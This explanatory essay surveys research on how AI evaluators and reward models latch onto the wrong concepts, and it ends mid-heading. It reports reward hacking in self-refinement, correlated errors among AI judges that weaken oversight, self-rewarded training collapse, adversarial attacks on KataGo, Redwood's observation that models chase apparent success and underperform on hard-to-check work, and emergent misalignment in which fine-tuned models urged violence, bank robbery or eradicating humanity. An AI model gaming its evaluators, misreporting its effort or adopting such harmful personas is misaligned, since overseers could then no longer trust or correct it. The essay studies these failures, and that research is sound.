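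Then they made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. The actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas an actor with the critic's goal should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, while the designers wanted the agent to get the coin.

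A less dramatic reading is that neither head had been trained on any state beyond the wall. A game ended when the agent reached the coin, so the critic's estimate was accurate for every position in training, and for the actor, pressing right had nearly always been a good move. Both outputs may have been extrapolations from training, with nothing worth calling a goal behind them. Even so, they extrapolated in different directions from the same features, which is less surprising given Garcin and colleagues' finding that actors and critics need different information.

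A shared trunk therefore doesn't guarantee that the planner and the evaluator use the same concept, or that either uses the intended one. When their concepts differ, the system's behavior depends heavily on which head controls it. PPO uses the critic only during training, so the agent followed the actor's habit at the permeable wall. If a search had used this critic to compare future positions, the agent might well have hovered at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every state.

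The result is weaker evidence about a system with a rich world model. This trunk learned only from playing the game for reward, and the experiments don't establish whether it represented the coin separately from the wall. Both heads may have failed to use an available concept, or the trunk may have lacked that concept, in which case a network that had learned about coins in some other way might have done better. The keys and chests result is less ambiguous, since an agent can hardly play that game without telling keys from chests.

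### One bit from a person

In a follow-up in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to have the agent list the candidate concepts and let a person choose. Their ordinary agent, trained as in the original experiment, got the randomly placed coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 new levels. A simple script that kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.5 per cent, so the ordinary agent did little to seek out the coin and mostly just ran into it.

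Their method starts from the rewarded and unrewarded situations in the training levels. The agent then explores 50 levels of the new kind without receiving any reward, and the algorithm looks for reward functions that fit the old data but differ on the new. It found two, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The researchers could show a person a typical image for each and ask which was correct. With that one answer and some further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. A cautious version that received no answer and pursued the average of the two functions got it in 65.4 per cent.

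This supports the argument that pointing an evaluator at the intended concept takes little human input, at least in a simple game. One answer was enough because the algorithm had narrowed the options to two candidates that a person could tell apart at a glance. But the evidence comes from only one game, and Aligned AI was testing its own proprietary algorithm, which the paper does not describe in enough detail for others to check. Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

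In the vault example, the method would fail at the last step. An algorithm might correctly produce two reward functions, one for a safe diamond and one for a picture of a safe diamond. If it illustrated each with a camera image, the two images could be identical. The person would need some other way to see what the system's world model represents in each case, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues set out to solve.

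### What reward models latch on to

The same question applies to language models on a larger scale, because they contain far more concepts that a reward model could use. *Generalization Analogies* (2023), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, was an early systematic test. They built 69 distribution shifts of eight types, training reward models on comparisons from one kind of task and testing them on another. A reward model that had learned to score how well an answer follows instructions should have been able to do so on the new task too.

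In tests by Clymer and colleagues, reward models by default tended to favour answers that sounded like ordinary internet text, which the underlying language models had been trained on, rather than answers that followed instructions. Methods that worked with the networks' internal representations generalized better than standard fine-tuning, which suggests that the networks had useful concepts that fine-tuning often failed to use. But those methods still often confused following instructions with other behaviour that had accompanied it. The researchers collected the 15 hardest distribution shifts into a benchmark so that others could measure progress.

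The language models of 2023 were much weaker than current ones, so the result is best read as historical. Later tests have had mixed results. In the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, larger reward models did better on facts and mathematics but not on precise instructions. This may partly be a failure of skill, since checking an exact requirement can be hard for a network.

People who work closely with the newest models disagree about what training has led them to pursue. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that seek apparent success, as one would expect if training environments reward work that looks finished. Its writer finds that models hardly seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, though he suspects this has partly separate causes. He also found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well aligned in practice than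 Anthropic's descriptions had led him to expect. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for readers inside Anthropic, says instead that most current models are "pretty well aligned".

Neither judgement is a controlled measurement. The pattern Redwood's writer reports resembles a human simulator, because the work is worst where a reader would have the most trouble noticing flaws. But a system that lacks the skill for such tasks would also do poor work there. To tell the two cases apart, one would need to know whether the system could do better if it had a reason to.

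### Which mistakes get corrected

If an evaluator attaches to the wrong concept, Yudkowsky's argument that reality "hits back" is a reason to expect that nothing will reveal and correct the mistake. In a passage Byrnes quotes at length, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects wrong beliefs through the wrong predictions they cause, whereas many different goals fit the same training cases and remain stable when a system reflects on them.

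Lucius Bushnaq developed the argument in August 2026, in a post written at Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Like Soares, he thinks many kinds of training can make a model more skilled. If engineers mean to teach a model weather data and accidentally give it the Spanish Wikipedia, it will still know more. Even a model that learns to cheat a difficult test gains some skill. But a mistake in the training meant to instil human values doesn't help teach those values, because a model can learn them only from feedback about them.

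He also doubts that a system with the right values would score best in training. For example, raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity, and a system that cared about people might spend effort on questions that don't help it solve the calculus problems it is trained on. Training would then favor some other goal that suits it slightly better. The 200 misjudged trips are a specific example of this problem.

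His main example compares two faults that training might leave behind. In one, a model has learned that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2. When it later uses such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong. The model can trace the fault, recalculate and learn to distrust the rule without a trainer's help.

In the other, the data meant to teach niceness also rewarded flattery, and the model has come to value seeming nice and making people dependent on it. If the model notices this, it has no failure to learn from that would show the desire is a mistake, because its code still compiles and its bridges still stand. It can judge the desire only by its other desires, which may lead it to drop the flattery, drop the niceness or combine them into something new. Bushnaq sees the same difference in people. They try to calm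 the adrenaline rush that once helped them escape from tigers and now spoils their mathematics tests, but they feel no need to correct a desire for sex that contraception has separated from reproduction.

A shared world model would pass some corrections on to the evaluator but not others. If the taxi confuses schools with offices, its traffic forecasts will be wrong at closing time. Training that fixes the forecasts also gives the evaluator better information about schools, provided its scoring head adapts to the change. But if the evaluator is attached to passengers' nervousness instead of the intended concept, no forecast fails. The taxi correctly predicts that passengers will feel safe, so everything it can observe suggests that the evaluator works.

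### Replies to the asymmetry

Defenders answer that penalizing a bad answer in preference training adjusts a network by the same procedure that corrects a bad prediction, and that developers can make the examples as numerous and varied as their budget allows. Physical reality affects a network's weights only through an error that engineers chose to measure, and they can also choose to measure how well the network's answers match people's preferences.

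This is correct about training. In the 2 per cent experiment, a modest number of examples with accurate rewards redirected agents that would otherwise have run past the coin. But training corrects the network to match recorded preferences, which may differ from what people want. Preference labels are also harder to obtain than facts, and they stop arriving when people stop supplying them. Bushnaq's examples concern a system that keeps learning after that point. The CoinRun agents had stopped learning when the researchers tested them, so they couldn't correct their skills or their goals, and their failure is not evidence for this part of the argument.

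Another reply is that values could correct themselves if they started out roughly right. A system that wanted to do what its developers intended would treat any difference between its wishes and theirs as an error to fix, and would get better at finding these errors as it became more capable. Bushnaq accepts that this is possible, but objects that the developers first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the system's decisions.

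This reply is easier to assess if the goal is a pointer, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because some mistakes about values then become mistakes about facts. If the taxi aims to avoid roads that residents mind, a false belief about what they mind will lead to wrong predictions of what they say and do, and ordinary learning can correct it. But ordinary learning can't correct a pointer that was aimed at complaints from the start. So the asymmetry doesn't cover all of a system's values, but it still covers the choice of what the goal points to, and the rest depends on that choice.

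People also improve their judgement without any outside check. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians who shut themselves in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. They have no proof-checking program, but they can tell whether ideas fit together, and they get better at it. Looking for inconsistencies is a less reliable way for a system to refine its values. As Yudkowsky pointed out, consistency removes most false ideas in mathematics, but a thoroughly consistent set of values may still be one that nobody intended.

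### How closely people supervise

Byrnes partly reconciles the two sides by noting that they imagine different amounts of supervision. Optimists imagine people giving their opinion of each new option as an AI system discovers it, while pessimists imagine the system making discoveries for a long time with nobody checking. In the pessimists' case, the opinions people have already given may guide the system well on options similar to those they judged, but its discoveries become less and less similar to them.

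He thinks the optimists are right about how people used language models in 2025, when he was writing. He doesn't expect this to last, because systems that can make discoveries on their own will be more useful, and someone will build them. Testing before release doesn't reassure him much, because he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can observe his own mind directly, yet he is still radically uncertain about what humanity will be like in the distant future.

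A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that current models start from a much better specification than Ev gave her humans. She gave them crude drives such as hunger, but a language model learns from court judgments, works of philosophy and millions of stories about how people felt. The commenter added that if capabilities also grow gradually, developers can find what is missing in each generation and add it to the next. Byrnes answered that these points concern progress made by people who keep giving AI systems more data and better training. He worries about systems that learn without limit by themselves, as humans did with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, and he doesn't think experience with today's models can settle what will happen with such systems.

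Some optimists accept that systems will work alone but expect good motivations to last anyway. They expect a system that wants to solve its assigned engineering problem to use its inventiveness on that problem. Byrnes asks what would stop it from also inventing new ways to satisfy whatever drives training gave it. Soares has argued that a system must think about its own thinking to make discoveries, and that this leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees, and calls this step neither fine by default nor doomed.

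Developers might also do better than Ev by finding the intended concept inside the system and making it the goal directly. Ev couldn't make genetic fitness an explicit aim, but developers have some tools for examining a network's representations. Byrnes says only that such plans are not completely certain to cause human extinction, and he leans towards pessimism. The chosen concept would have to keep its meaning as the system repeatedly revised its world model. There is no precedent for this, because Ev never fixed a learned concept as a permanent goal in humans.

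His reconciliation seems right, but it covers only how often people check, and what they can see when they check matters as much. Someone watching the CoinRun agent for a minute would notice it running past the coin, but even a full day of watching the vault's camera would reveal nothing about a theft that the camera doesn't show. Frequent supervision corrects an evaluator that has attached to the end of the level, but each check again rewards one that has attached to the supervisors' own approval.

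Byrnes also describes an option he calls a cop-out, in which developers could give AI systems social and moral drives that resemble human ones and agree to count as good whatever those systems come to want after learning and reflection. Most parents are similarly content to leave the future to the next generation without knowing what it will value. The evaluator would then not need to attach to a fixed concept, but the developers would still have to get the drives right, and Byrnes doesn't think current training produces such drives by default.

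## Whether a planner exploits errors that its evaluator shares

An evaluator's mistake does harm only when the planner chooses an option that benefits from it. Suppose children play in a lane, but the taxi's shared layers represent it as an ordinary quiet street. The part that scores routes will overrate the lane, and the part that proposes routes has no information that would reveal the mistake.

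People could draw opposite predictions from this. An optimist can argue that the taxi will never choose the lane in order to exploit its wrong score, since that would require the taxi to represent the children. A planner that shares its evaluator's blind spots should then be safer than a clever planner with a cruder evaluator. A pessimist can reply that no part of the taxi will catch the mistake either, and that the taxi can still choose the lane without representing why it scores well.

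### Aiming at errors and selecting for them

The optimist is thinking of deliberate exploitation, where the system represents an option as worse than its score and chooses it for the score anyway. The pessimist is worried about blind selection, where the system takes the highest score and so picks overrated options more often than it should. The planner in the calculation with a thousand options selected blindly, since it had no information about the errors.

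Deliberate exploitation is faster than blind search. A blind planner that compares ten options will come across the earlier one-in-a-thousand glitch about 1 per cent of the time, while a planner that represents what causes the glitch can produce it at the first attempt. So if a shared world model keeps the planner from recognizing the evaluator's errors, it should delay the damage, although the planner could still come across them by searching longer.

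Training makes it hard to tell from outside whether a planner represents its evaluator's errors or only produces options that benefit from them. After thousands of updates, a network may produce overrated options every time without representing that they are overrated, because the training procedure did the searching and it compares only scores.

Millidge is generally optimistic, but he grants that a policy may find weaknesses in a reward model if it optimizes directly against the reward model, nothing holds it near its starting behaviour, and it has much greater representational power than the reward model. In 2024 he thought such a gap in representational power was typical of systems at the time. Using one network as both planner and evaluator closes the gap, but the network may still optimize directly against its own scores with nothing holding it near its starting behaviour. It is also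 unclear how much the gap matters, since the larger of Gao and colleagues' two language models didn't exploit a fixed reward model noticeably more than the smaller one.

Shared errors also make checks less useful. Suppose a second evaluator scores the winner from the thousand options. Its errors are as large as the original evaluator's and somewhat correlated with them.

| Correlation between the two evaluators' errors | Winner's original score | Score from the second evaluator | True value |
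|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 4.58 | 4.35 | 2.29 |

The winner is equally good in every row. On average, the second evaluator reveals the whole overestimate when the errors are independent, but only a tenth of it when their correlation is 0.9.

### One model as author and judge

Language models allow a direct test, because the same model can write a text and then score it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 improve 23 college application essays written by people. Acting as a judge, the model scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality and gave advice. Under different instructions, it then revised the essay as the author. It went through this cycle five times. Three human annotators scored each version by the same criteria,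 and no annotator scored more than one version from the same series of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones. Human scores fell at the last revision, while the judge's stayed high. Both kept rising only for grammar. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and human scores were rising by the end. This fits the hope that better models judge their own work better, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now long out of date.

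The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds of the exchange the author and the judge could read, giving each either one or three. GPT-3.5's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles received the same rounds, and they diverged more with three rounds than with one. When the roles received different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge rely on the same misleading features because they are the same model, so revision moves the essay towards a text that both misjudge. One of their controls complicates this explanation, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that had not read the exchange gave the essays scores that stayed close to the human ones. This copy had the same weights, so if the weights alone caused the misjudgment, it should have overrated the essays too.

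The shared conversation therefore seems to have caused much of the problem, perhaps because a judge that can read its own advice gives the author credit for following it. The study never paired two different models, so it can't show how much the shared weights contributed.

### Evaluators with a common history

Two evaluators can make similar errors because they started from the same network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. The five networks of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, they then made five reward models from each network. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on data like their training data.

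The researchers had one reward model pick the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, then had the others score its choice. These are the average scores for the largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters:

| Summaries compared | Score from the model that chose | From models with the same pretraining run | From models with another pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
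| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 0.53 higher than reward models from other pretraining runs did. Scores from reward models that shared its pretraining run did not reveal about half of this overestimate, and at the two smaller model sizes they did not reveal more than 70 per cent of it. The true overestimate may be larger, because the reward models from other runs were trained on the same preference data.

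An obvious remedy is to average several evaluators. The researchers compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same language model, using a larger reward model as judge. When a single reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, its choice won 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90 per cent.

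Averaging several reward models still left some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a chat assistant against the average of five reward models from different training runs. About 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were written as lists, compared with roughly 50 per cent of the trained assistant's answers. In a summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all gave higher scores to these changes, so their average did too.

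The thousand-option calculation shows why adding evaluators has limits. Choosing by the average score of five evaluators with independent errors raises the winner's true value from 2.29 to 2.96. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the value rises only to 2.39, and no number of such evaluators could raise it above 2.42.

#### Judges that make the same mistakes

Choosing a judge from another developer doesn't guarantee independence either. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes. Accurate models agree often by chance. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

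$$\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Their version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how probable each model considers each answer.

Nine language models then judged other models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. When adjusted for the accuracy of the judged models, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41 per cent).

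A judge without an answer key relies on what it has learned. If it has the same misconception as the model that wrote an answer, it will mark the wrong answer as right, even without favouritism.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, which is a reason to worry about supervising capable models with other capable models. But the study measured similarity using multiple-choice questions, and it found only correlations. To establish the cause, researchers would need to make a model's mistakes less typical without making the model worse.

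Differences between models also helped in training. In experiments where a small model labelled data for a larger one, the larger model improved most on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between the models' similarity and the improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

### Models trained on their own answers

A model that supplies its own reward has no outside evaluator. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics. The model answered each problem 32 times, and the training procedure rewarded every answer that matched the most common one, right or wrong.

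At first, training on the self-assigned reward worked about as well as training with the correct answers. With all three training sets, it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new competition problems, and with two of them the best accuracy essentially matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. With the third, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept producing gains. The self-assigned reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Longer training on one of the other sets led to a similar collapse.

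*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, with this kind of reward, the probability of a model's most likely answer to a problem approaches 1 whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time on seven problems. On three others, it gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent. Its accuracy starts at 54 per cent. Once it always gives its most likely answer, its accuracy rises to 70 per cent, although it has learned no new mathematics and now gets three problems wrong every time. It earns the full reward on all ten, so the reward gives it no incentive to correct those three.

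The early gains and later collapse appear to be general. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several rewards that come only from a model's own outputs, including majority votes and measures of confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched the correct answers, and less on changes to the training method. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

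An example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) suggests that an evaluator can miss errors even when the model has the relevant information. After 846 steps of training with majority votes on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to a question about dissolving sugar and another about a spinning wheel, although its written reasoning contained the correct result both times. Every sampled answer was 0, so the model received full reward. Training had separated the final answer from the reasoning, and the evaluator could not detect this because it only counted matching answers. Nothing in the example suggests that the model planned this.

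The remedies that helped all used something other than raw agreement. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy peaks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer both the original question and a rephrased version, and uses votes across the two as the reward. With three Qwen models, vote accuracy remained stable, whereas it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. A model that gave the same answer to every question would still agree with itself across both versions, so rephrasing makes collapse less likely but can't rule it out.

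He and colleagues also tried self-verification, in which the model checks its own solutions. The model kept improving without the usual collapse, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. If the result is confirmed, a model can usefully judge its own work when judging involves a different computation from answering.

Researchers have not established when training without correct answers works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) lists studies in which models collapsed or lost a correct answer because the consensus was wrong. It also cites evidence that some reported gains came from meaningless rewards or from test material in the training data, so the early successes may partly overstate what self-judgement contributes.

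### KataGo's blind spot

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it has a policy head and a value head on one shared network, and its search uses both. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues developed an opponent that won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo, though human amateurs could beat that opponent.

The opponent won by leading KataGo into positions that its network evaluated wrongly. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell only one move before the opponent captured a large ring of its stones. The policy head had helped choose the moves that led to the capture, so neither its output nor the value head's had indicated the danger early enough to be useful.

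KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its training supports both predictions about shared errors. Its opponent had the same blind spot and so seldom tried to exploit it, as the optimist would expect. But game results correct the value head only for the kinds of position that the games reach, so thousands of GPU-days of training failed to remove the error.

More search made KataGo harder to beat but required much more computation. The table gives the success rates of opponents that used this type of attack. Each retrained or redesigned version of KataGo faced an opponent that had trained further against that version or a closely related one.

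| Version of KataGo or similar program | Search steps per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before retraining | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, before retraining | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, retrained on such positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, retrained on such positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, with further retraining | 4,096 | 65% |
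| May 2024, with further retraining | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Similar program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Some of these figures are rough because Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two highest search settings and 40 against the May 2023 version with 100,000 steps. Ten million steps take over an hour per move, even on a powerful home computer. Search presumably helps when it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the value head evaluates correctly. A shallower search relies on the same mistaken estimates.

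Retraining worked well against opponents that stayed the same. After KataGo's developers started about one training game in 1,250 from positions of this type, the original opponent lost all 50 games against a retrained version using only 32 search steps. But after further training, the opponent began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated between improving the opponent and retraining KataGo. The final version of KataGo nearly always beat the earlier opponents, but not the one that had trained against it last.

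A newly developed opponent won 81 per cent of games against that final version when KataGo used 512 search steps, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096, so retraining and search together provided some protection. The December 2023 version also had a different weakness, which led it to give away two stones for no good reason and lose as a result. An opponent that exploited this won 91 per cent of games at 512 steps, but did less well against deeper search.

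Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and it had the same weakness with rings of stones. They concluded that the original type of network was not the cause and that self-play was a likely remaining explanation. A program that plays only against an opponent of the same strength that reasons the same way may never have to correct the errors they share.

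None of these experiments compared a shared network with separate networks for policy and value, so they don't show that sharing created the blind spot. Wang and colleagues found that their opponent also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. Both are strong Go programs with their own weights but similar training methods, so similar training was enough to produce shared errors, as it was with the reward models.

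A ring of stones also takes two players to build, which may be why KataGo seldom ran into the problem in self-play. But if the lane where children play gets the highest score, the taxi can drive there without anyone else's help.

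## How far trained values travel when one network does everything

Many agents built on language models have no separate evaluator at run time. A reward model may have helped train the network, but the finished agent uses a single set of weights to read a request, consider its options and choose its next step. If the taxi firm's cars worked this way, a car would tend to take or avoid the lane where children play, but it would have no scoring head that an engineer could check for overrating the lane.

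For such a system, "values" can mean stable tendencies in what it chooses, which researchers measure across many situations. A taxi that avoids a school road only when the passenger mentions children may have learned to respond to a word. If it also drives gently past hospitals and reports a scraped wing mirror that nobody saw, a more general tendency is a better explanation. This definition doesn't assume that anything inside the network resembles a goal.

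If models have general tendencies, those that do well on one test of conduct should usually do well on others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI checked this for the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, using tests of deception, flattery, cheating on coding tasks and much else. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both tests rank the models identically. Shuffled data gave at most about 0.03, so the tests have a little in common. Some of that correlation may arise because newer models do better on many tests for unrelated reasons. Training experiments are more informative, because researchers can change one kind of behaviour and see what else changes.

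### Why training on one case can change another

Suppose the taxi's network has one feature for a school ahead, one for a hospital ahead and one for vulnerable people nearby. Its inclination to take a road is a weighted sum of the features that road activates. The school road activates the school and vulnerable-people features, the hospital road activates the hospital and vulnerable-people features, and the ring road activates none.

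The firm now penalizes a trip past the school. A simple training step lowers the weight of each active feature by, say, 0.5. The car's inclination to take the school road falls by 1, and its inclination to take the hospital road falls by 0.5, although no trainer mentioned hospitals. The ring road is unaffected. For a step of size η on a training case with features **h**₁, the change for another case with features **h**₂ is

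$$\Delta=-\eta\,(\mathbf{h}_1\cdot\mathbf{h}_2)$$

The more features two cases share, the more training on one affects the other. If the firm instead rewarded speeding past the school, the minus sign would become a plus, and the car would become more willing to speed past the hospital too. Real networks are more complicated, since training also changes the features, but this is the basic reason to expect shared representations to spread both good and bad values.

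### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known example of such spread is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned (briefly trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them, a suggestion to use violence to make quick money and a call to eradicate humanity.

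In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

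Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model became increasingly misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers, even though a reward is a single number with far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to itself as a "bad boy" persona.

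### Features behind the change

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test prompts had risen most after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction **d** to the activity **h** in one layer:

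$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{d}$$

The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models. They propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because this makes those answers more probable. The same character also behaves badly in many other ways. Like the taxi's feature for vulnerable people, the character is something that otherwise unrelated cases share.

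Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17 to 35 per cent of test samples. Versions trained on good advice in the same fields never exceeded 0.5 per cent. Steering with one feature raised the rate in an aligned Gemma 3 model to 62 per cent, well above the rate fine-tuning had produced. Most of the features that looked relevant had no effect when tested this way, but randomly chosen features had even less effect overall.

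How far a lesson spreads also depends on the form of the training data, not just its meaning. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written web pages, such as stories about villains and domination, that strongly activated the harmful features. This didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did.

Jeremiah Giordani argues for a rival explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which compares the internal activity of three versions of one coding model. He proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training and exposes what was underneath. Erosion may well contribute, but it can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and it became about as broadly misaligned as the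 ordinary version.

### Uneven spread

If the change spreads through shared representations, it should spread furthest to prompts that the network represents similarly to the training prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They recorded two models' internal activity on training and test prompts before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the activity in similar directions for both kinds of prompt. By one of their two measures, the shifts were more similar when the activity on test and training prompts had overlapped more beforehand. The activity before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless the later answers were. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the taxi calculation.

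Domingues and colleagues measured the unevenness in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and left out test items from the same field as the training data. If r is how often a model misbehaved before fine-tuning and r′ how often it did afterwards, the shift is

$$\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A model that went from giving deceptive answers half the time to giving them three quarters of the time would have a shift of 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The last column shows the change in scores on general ability tests.

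| Model (billions of parameters) | All eight behaviours | Deception | Weapons | Ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (14) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.18 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.08 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.04 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.04 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.02 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.05 | +0.6 |
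| Gemma 4 (31) | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.00 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | +0.2 |

Matched training on good answers produced almost no shift. Model size made no clear difference, and the near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may only mean that the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of its unusual architecture. Training on the original insecure-code data barely changed these models' results on Betley's eight main questions, although it raised discrimination by 0.18.

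In six of the eight models, ability changed by less than two points while conduct often changed a great deal. This favours Soares's view that a system's goals can change without its skills changing too. The evidence is less reliable than the table suggests, because the fine-tuned models gave more incoherent answers, which Domingues and colleagues had to exclude, and they trained each combination only once.

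Emergent misalignment may also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of it from the insecure-code model with 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, traced a similar quick recovery largely to an unintended difference in answer length. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and even to stop the second round of risky advice from bringing it back. The safe answers were much longer, though, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the risky advice could misalign the model again.

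### Training on beneficial traits

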